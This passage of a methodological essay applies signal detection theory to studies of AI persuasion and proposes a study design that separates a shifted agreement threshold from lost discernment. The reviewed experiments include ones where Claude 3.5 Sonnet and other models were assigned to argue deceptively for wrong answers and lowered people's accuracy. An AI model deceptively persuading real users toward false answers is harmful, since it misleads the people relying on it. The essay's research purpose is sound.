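Jones and colleagues also combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the person and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. Among people who had been 50% confident, true arguments were about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade than false ones. Among those who had been 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. It widened because the predicted chance of being persuaded fell more with confidence among people who had been right (from 82% to 60%) than among people who had been wrong (from 83% to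 77%). The signal detection measure d' rose from 0.04 to 0.49.

Unlike confident wrong answers, confident right answers probably come with reasons that people can use against the AI. This is an encouraging sign that people's confidence was somewhat informative, even though many of their most confident answers were wrong. But the AI's behavior may also have contributed to the advantage for true answers, because it openly abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer and in only one of 1,467 where it had to defend a true one. Removing those conversations weakened the overall advantage (p = 0.053) but not its link with confidence.

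One-line hints gave true answers no such advantage. In the first four trials of Experiment 3 without feedback, hints persuaded people of true answers 25% of the time and of false ones 32%, while conversations did so 81% and 48% of the time. People apparently needed to hear the case for a false answer before they could find a flaw in it. Oddly, those who had resisted false arguments in the early conversations were just as easy to persuade in the last one, as though they had rejected the arguments without drawing any conclusion about the adviser.

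### The same person, helped and deceived

The clearest evidence of a moved criterion comes from an experiment that included a group without a persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question, so almost everyone encountered both kinds of argument.

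Without a persuader, people were right 70.2% of the time. That is equivalent to agreeing with a silent adviser 70.2% of the time when it is right and 29.8% when it is wrong, which makes the three groups comparable:

| Persuader | Right answers when it argued for the right one | Wrong answers when it argued for the wrong one | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |
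| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |

Claude had no effect on d'. It pushed people toward whichever answer it was defending by 0.40 standard deviations, whether that answer was right or wrong. This same-sized push lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when Claude was deceptive and raised it by only 12.2 when Claude was honest, because people were already right most of the time and had less room to improve. This matches the previous section's model of persuasion as a fixed push.

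Some questions were forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise, and nobody knew the answers during the conversation. These forecasts add slight noise to the figures but affect all three groups. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, fits the pattern less well. In that experiment, c was −0.39 and d' fell from 1.37 to 1.17, so people may have lost some discrimination as well as becoming readier to agree.

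As the quiz went on, Claude became less persuasive, mainly when it was wrong. The share of people who followed it to a wrong answer fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, while the share who followed it to a right one fell by only 0.45, which was not statistically significant. On the fitted lines, agreement with wrong answers fell from 53% to 39%, and agreement with right answers fell from about 91% to 87%. Most of this difference came from people becoming less willing to agree with Claude in general, rather than better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their criterion for agreeing rose from −0.69 to −0.41, while d', which measures how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rose only from about 1.25 to 1.40. The stricter criterion reduced agreement with wrong answers more because a given shift changes percentages near 50% much more than percentages near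 90%.

Liu and colleagues found that people's agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. The drop may partly reflect who these people were, since people who know more are more likely to have this experience and also to resist persuasion. But agreement didn't drop in the same way with human persuaders, which makes that explanation less likely.

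Participants rated their confidence in every answer, but the main analyses concern accuracy and agreement. Ten answers per participant are too few to estimate meta-d' reliably for each person, though a hierarchical analysis might estimate it for the whole group.

An experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) also compared honest and deceptive AI, using explanations of true and false claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment's deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the accurate ones, raising belief in false claims and lowering belief in true ones. Like the deceptive AI in the previous section, such explanations would lower d' even if readers weighed evidence as well as before. The result concerns belief, and a type 2 analysis would also need data on whether people were less confident in the verdicts that the AI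 had led them to get wrong.

### Does the benefit last?

An AI that argues for the correct answer makes people more accurate while they talk to it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also learn to judge for themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items on their own.

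Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. People changed their verdict in 81% of the cases where they had been wrong and kept it in 99% of those where they had been right. But on the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first (p < 0.001). Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI, fell by 6.8 points, which was not significant. The drop on the new items may therefore have come partly from tiredness or from relying on the AI a few minutes earlier.

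On new items, accuracy fell by 12.9 points for fakes from one session to the next, but by only 1.5 points for real items. If people had only become more inclined to answer "real", their accuracy on real items should have risen. It didn't, so the data suggest that they also became worse at telling real items from fakes.

That conclusion is tentative. The estimate for real items is so uncertain that accuracy on them could have risen by nearly 9 points over the whole study. A shift in the criterion alone could also fit the results if people recognized about nine real items in ten from the start, because they would have had little room to improve. Each person judged only four new items per session. Because no group did the same task without an AI, Rani and colleagues can't tell whether the AI caused the decline or people simply became careless by the third session. Participants rated their confidence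 in each verdict, but the main results are about accuracy.

Training people to spot misinformation can instead make them more sceptical of true news as well as fake. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players about the tricks used in fake news. Earlier analyses had compared players' average ratings. The reanalysis used ROC curves and found that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but did make players more inclined to call everything false.

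The usual way of reporting results makes this easy to miss. The first reader from the beginning believes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If training makes her criterion stricter by 0.45, she will believe 65% of true claims and 24% of false ones. A researcher who looked only at false claims would report a 16-point fall in belief in misinformation, but the reader's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d') would still be 1.10.

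*Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (2024), a later study by Leder and colleagues, found that adding practice with feedback did improve discrimination. The reanalysis is therefore a good argument against those versions of the games, but not against training in general. These experiments didn't test persuasion by an AI, but anyone who tests a warning about AI persuasion should expect the same problem, because a warning could easily make people distrust true answers as much as false ones.

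### How sure the AI sounds

The AI's tone also affects how much people change their beliefs. Wu and colleagues had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's response and rate them again. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Ratings moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Neutral responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not significantly increase switching compared with hedged ones.

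These averages combine facts and opinions. For the facts alone, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after people saw the AI's response, which corresponds to d' rising from about 0.7 to 1.7 for an unbiased reader. But the AI was always right about the facts, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 100% on them. The data therefore can't show whether people recognized good answers or were just ready to agree. They also can't show that a neutral tone is best for readers, because any tone that made people follow this AI more would have made them more accurate, and the same tone would have made them less accurate if the AI had always been wrong.

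The researchers excluded ten people who were right on fewer than half of the factual claims. Since the AI was always right, these people had rejected or misunderstood its answers, and excluding them makes the AI look slightly more influential. Even among those who remained, people misidentified which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position 19.3% of the time, but away from the position they thought it had taken only 12.2% of the time. These misreadings add noise that could look like poor judgement in a signal detection analysis.

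The slider would suit a type 2 analysis well because people couldn't leave it at 50, so every rating of a factual claim contains both a verdict and a level of confidence. With 12 factual claims per person, the data could show whether, for the whole group, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones better before or after the AI's response.

A label can make people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even when the text stays the same. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people the same news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and told different groups that the author was a human, an AI or a combination of the two. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, fallacious comments scored 3.35 with the human label and 2.53 with the AI label, while sound comments scored about the same with either. If the human label had only made people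 more lenient, the sound comments should have scored higher too, and their average of 3.84 left room for that. The human label therefore seems to have reduced this ability. People's confidence was similarly high in every group, so it did not reflect the difference in their judgement.

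## How should a study be designed when the threshold may move?

Researchers can design a study to distinguish a shift in a reader's threshold from a change in sensitivity, even though they can't prevent the shift. The example below tests whether an AI's arguments make readers worse at telling true claims from false ones, or worse at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones. It needs 60 readers and 300 claims, mainly to produce enough mistakes to analyse.

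### Claims and arguments

The researchers start with 300 statements from AI answers and prepare a true and a false version of each, for example with the right and the wrong date. Every reader sees 150 true and 150 false versions. Some readers see the true version of a statement and others see the false one, so true and false claims cover the same subjects. Other people judge the claims beforehand without AI, and the researchers drop those that nearly everyone or nearly no one gets right.

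Researchers should choose claims based on other people's answers. If they instead use the reader's own first confidence, as Jones and colleagues did, regression to the mean could look like an effect of the argument.

An AI then writes two arguments of about 100 words for each version, one arguing that it is true and the other that it is false. Prepared arguments are less realistic than a live conversation, and probably less persuasive, but every reader gets the same ones. Someone has to check that each argument supports its assigned side. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about their test materials, it refused all five times and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why, so they used code to insert errors into its drafts. Jones and colleagues told their model in the prompt that false information was allowed and that participants had consented to temporary deception.

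For each reader, a computer assigns the claims at random:

| | AI argues "true" | AI argues "false" | No argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| False claims | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the AI always argued for the truth, a reader who always agreed with it would look perfectly discerning. With all six cells, the researchers can separate agreement from discernment and compare an honest AI with a deceptive one.

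### What each reader does

The reader gives a verdict on the claim and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. She then reads the argument, or an unrelated passage of the same length if the claim has no argument, and gives a new verdict and rating. At about a minute per claim, this takes five one-hour sessions. Each session contains ten claims from every cell in random order, so tiredness affects all the conditions about equally.

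The claims without an argument show how much people change their answers just because they were asked twice, an amount Jones and colleagues had to assume. These claims also matter for the M-ratio, because extra time lets people notice mistakes, which can raise the M-ratio even without an argument.

Giving a first verdict might make people reluctant to change it. Adding a group who answer only once, after the argument, would show how large that effect is.

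Readers don't learn the correct answers until the end, because feedback would teach them to change their thresholds during the test. The researchers tell everyone that half the claims are true. They also tell half the readers that the AI's side was chosen at random. Those readers are making a mistake if they follow the AI's side, but the others may be trusting it reasonably.

### Analysing the conditions before pooling them

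The researchers calculate d', c and the confidence criteria separately for each condition. To find the criterion for a highly confident "true", they count only highly confident "true" answers as "true" and apply the usual formula for c. They repeat this for the other confidence levels.

Suppose a reader has a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of 0 without an argument, and is highly confident when the evidence is more than 1 from the midpoint. With arguments, her pooled d' is 1.15. At least three different effects could explain the drop:

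| Effect of the arguments | d' and c when AI argues "true" | d' and c when AI argues "false" | Pooled d' | Pooled M-ratio | Pooled type 2 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50, 0 | 1.50, 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All thresholds move by 0.75 | 1.50, −0.75 | 1.50, 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Only the verdict threshold moves by 0.75 | 1.50, −0.75 | 1.50, 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| She has less evidence | 1.15, 0 | 1.15, 0 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

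The pooled c is 0 in every row, so pooling hides the shift. Researchers can distinguish lost evidence from a moved threshold by calculating d' and c separately for each condition. They can then use the confidence criteria to check whether all the thresholds moved or only the verdict threshold did. When the AI argues "true", the criterion for a highly confident "true" is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. Researchers who want one overall figure should average the d' values from the separate conditions instead of pooling the responses.

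Even when the conditions are analysed separately, the threshold can move within a condition, because some arguments are more persuasive than others. Suppose that half the arguments for "true" have no effect and the other half move the reader's threshold by 1.5. Her d' is 1.5 for each half but 1.18 for the whole condition. A lower d' within a condition can therefore come from a moving threshold. To check for this, researchers can rank the arguments by how far they moved other readers and analyse the strong and weak ones separately.

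### How many errors are enough?

With 300 claims, each condition has 100, the minimum that Rahnev recommends per person. But meta-d' depends heavily on wrong verdicts, and a good reader gives few of them. A reader who is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 claims, spread over eight combinations of verdict and confidence level (two verdicts times four levels).

Even with only two confidence levels, luck has a large effect. Take a reader whose true M-ratio is 1 and who is highly confident about 61 of her 90 right verdicts. She should be highly confident about 1.1 of her 10 errors on average:

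| Highly confident errors | Chance of this number | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | No upper limit |
| 1 | 38% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.64 |

An individual M-ratio from data like these is almost useless. One more confident mistake lowers a participant's score by about 0.2. If she makes no confident mistakes, a higher meta-d' always fits her ratings better, so the estimate depends on the small constant that researchers add to each cell.

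Collecting 50 errors from one reader takes about 220 claims if she is right 77% of the time, 500 if she is right 90% of the time and 1,000 at 95%. Harder claims are therefore more efficient, as long as readers still do clearly better than chance. At around 77% accuracy, each reader makes about 23 errors per condition, and the whole group makes about 1,360.

That is plenty for a group comparison of d'. If d' is 1.5 in both conditions, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.39 for one reader and 0.05 for the average of 60 readers. The 0.05 leaves out differences in how the arguments affect people, so the true uncertainty will be larger.

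### What hierarchical fitting can and cannot repair

Fleming's hierarchical method is the natural choice for the group's M-ratio in each condition, because readers with few errors can still contribute.

However, the method doesn't guarantee trustworthy comparisons. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*, built 5,000 simulated experiments by resampling people and trials from 46 real datasets. The simulated groups did not differ, so a sound test should have found a difference about 5% of the time. The hierarchical method found one too often when it used a separate prior for each group, but not when it used a prior on the difference between the groups. Ordinary tests on individual M-ratios found too few differences, and tests on their logarithms found about the right number.

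Those simulations compared separate groups of people, but this study compares the same readers in three conditions, so the researchers should run a similar check on their own design. They can randomly shuffle the condition labels within each reader many times, refit the model each time, and count how often a difference appears.

Hierarchical fitting also can't correct an assumption that is wrong for every reader. If arguments shift every reader's verdict threshold but not their confidence criteria, the pooled M-ratio is too high for all of them. Adding more readers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The method can't recover an individual's score from a handful of errors either.

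### When the AI is nearly always right

As AI systems improve, false claims become rarer, so a representative sample of their answers gives a less precise estimate of d'. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 200 of its answers contain only 10 false claims. For a reader with a d' of 1.5, those 200 answers measure d' about as precisely as 38 claims split evenly between true and false.

Researchers can get around this by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and about a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments, which corresponds to a d' of 1.13. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the AI's own, so real mistakes are better where there are enough of them.

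Adding false claims can also change the threshold the researchers want to measure. For a reader with a d' of 1.5 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best criterion is about −2.0 when 95% of claims are true and 0 when half are. A reader who adapts to the share of false claims in the experiment will be far more suspicious there than at home.

There is good evidence that people adapt, although it comes from medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or not. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

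In a field experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling platform received feedback on a third of the images. Among the images without feedback, the share showing cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised that share from 20% to 50% among the images with feedback, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

A practice round with many false claims could make readers more suspicious throughout the main test. The size of the effect might differ from that in the study of cell images, where users had good reasons to change their criterion because the extra cancerous cells raised the share across all images from 20% to 30% and only the feedback images counted towards prizes.

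A second group could judge a set of claims in which only 10% are false. If d' is similar in both groups and only c differs, the results of the balanced test probably apply to everyday reading once the researchers allow for the different threshold. With 30 false claims per participant, the second group's data could show a change in d' or c but would be much less useful for estimating meta-d'.

### Asking which claim is true

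Because every claim has a true and a false version, the researchers can also show both and ask which is true. A general tendency to say "true" then has no effect, because it applies equally to both versions. A reader with a d' of 1.5 would choose correctly 86% of the time. She may prefer one side of the screen, but random placement keeps that preference from favouring the true version.

The problem returns if the AI argues for only one version. If the argument makes that version seem 0.75 truer, the reader chooses correctly 94% of the time when the AI argues for the true version and 70% when it argues for the false one, so the researchers still have to analyse the two cases separately. Seeing both versions also shows the reader exactly which detail is in doubt, which an ordinary AI answer doesn't do.

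### Asking which verdict is surer

Another method replaces the confidence scale with a comparison, in which the reader judges two claims and then says which of her verdicts is more likely to be right. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure subjective experience, calls this the confidence forced choice and describes it as largely free from bias. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* used it partly because the choices depend little on response bias. A reader's general boldness or caution has little effect on her choice, since she only compares her own two verdicts.

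*Confidence in incomplete visual search* applied the method to a task much like judging claims. In each of 280 trials, people said whether a small target was present in each of two displays, then chose which of their two answers they were more confident about. They didn't have to translate their confidence into a number.

When an ideal observer with a d' of 1.5 chooses which of two verdicts she is surer of, the chosen verdict is right 86% of the time and the other 69%. If her confidence were uninformative, both figures would be 77%. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022) developed a model for this task and a score called confidence efficiency, which Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) extended to confidence ratings. The score is 0 when people can't evaluate their decisions at all, 1 when they base their confidence on the same information as their decisions, and above 1 when they base it on additional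 information as well.

The method needs even more claims than ratings do. A pair is most informative when exactly one verdict is right, which happens in 35% of pairs at 77% accuracy and 18% at 90% accuracy. A hundred claims make 50 pairs, so a 90% accurate reader would have about nine such pairs.

Both claims in a pair should also come from the same condition and be about equally difficult. Otherwise, the reader might choose a verdict because it came with an argument or because she knows the subject better. The method removes only the confidence scale, so she still judges each claim against a threshold that can move.

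### Modelling and simulating the movement

The model by Vloeberghs and colleagues can track a slowly drifting criterion. It can also include known influences on each verdict, so the researchers can add the side the AI argued and estimate its effect separately from the drift. They should also let the effect of a claim's truth differ between conditions, because the standard model treats the reader's sensitivity as constant. Vloeberghs and colleagues tested the method with at least 500 trials per person, more than this study has, but they found that adding participants improved the group estimates more than lengthening the test did.

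Researchers can use simulation to test whether a moving threshold is enough to explain a result. The example program by Ranjan and colleagues simulates an observer with a fixed threshold of 0. Researchers can replace the 0 with a value that drifts or depends on which side the AI takes, and base confidence on the distance from that value. They then analyse the simulated responses with the standard method, as if the threshold had been fixed.

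Suppose d' is 1.5 without arguments and 1.2 in each argument condition, with an M-ratio of 1 throughout. A real loss of evidence would produce these results, but so would a criterion that varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.75, provided the confidence criteria move with it. The researchers can judge whether that much variation is plausible. If strong and weak arguments had much the same effect, and d' did not drop in the control, a loss of evidence is the better explanation.

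The type 2 area is also worth reporting beside the M-ratio. In the earlier table, it was 0.67 without an argument and between 0.63 and 0.71 with arguments, while the M-ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.63. The area was less misleading, but it still rose when only the verdict threshold moved.

None of these methods can fully separate persuasion from a change of threshold:

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | How persuasion can defeat it |
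|---|---|---|---|
| Asking which of two claims is true | Any preference for left or right is stable | Two claims to read per answer, in an unnatural format | An argument for one claim helps only that claim |
| Asking which verdict is surer | People can compare their confidence in two verdicts | One comparison for every two claims | An argument can make people surer of a wrong verdict, whether it changed the evidence or the threshold |
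| A moving-criterion model | The criterion drifts slowly and sensitivity is stable, unless the model includes other changes | Hundreds of verdicts per person | An argument that makes a claim seem truer looks the same as a lower criterion |
| Type 2 area beside M-ratio | No particular model of confidence | No extra data, but the area depends on difficulty and can't be calculated without errors | A deceptive AI lowers the area even if people use their evidence as well as before |
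| Simulating and refitting | The simulations include the kind of movement that really happened | Some programming | Simulated changes in evidence and in thresholds can produce identical responses |

The last two need no extra data, so there is little reason to leave them out. But the area can't be calculated for everybody. Maier and colleagues had to exclude people who made no errors, and in a study of persuasion those would be the readers who resisted best. If the study is mainly about metacognition, the most useful addition is to ask people which of their verdicts they are surer of, because this removes differences in how they use the confidence scale. If the main concern is d', it is more useful to ask which of two claims is true.

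### What a paper should report

Ranjan and colleagues recommend reporting how each measure is defined, the number of trials, the confidence scale and the rules for excluding data. To tell a shifted criterion from lost sensitivity, readers of the paper also need:

- the number of responses for each combination of truth, AI's side, verdict and confidence level, before and after the message
- d', c and every confidence criterion for each condition, including the control, with their uncertainty
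- the number of errors per person in each condition, and how the analysis handled empty cells
- the share of false claims in the practice round and the main test, and what participants knew about it
- how the researchers chose the claims and assigned the arguments, and whether participants received feedback
- the M-ratio and the type 2 area for each condition, with the priors for any hierarchical fit
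- how far the thresholds would have to move to produce the reported changes without any loss of sensitivity
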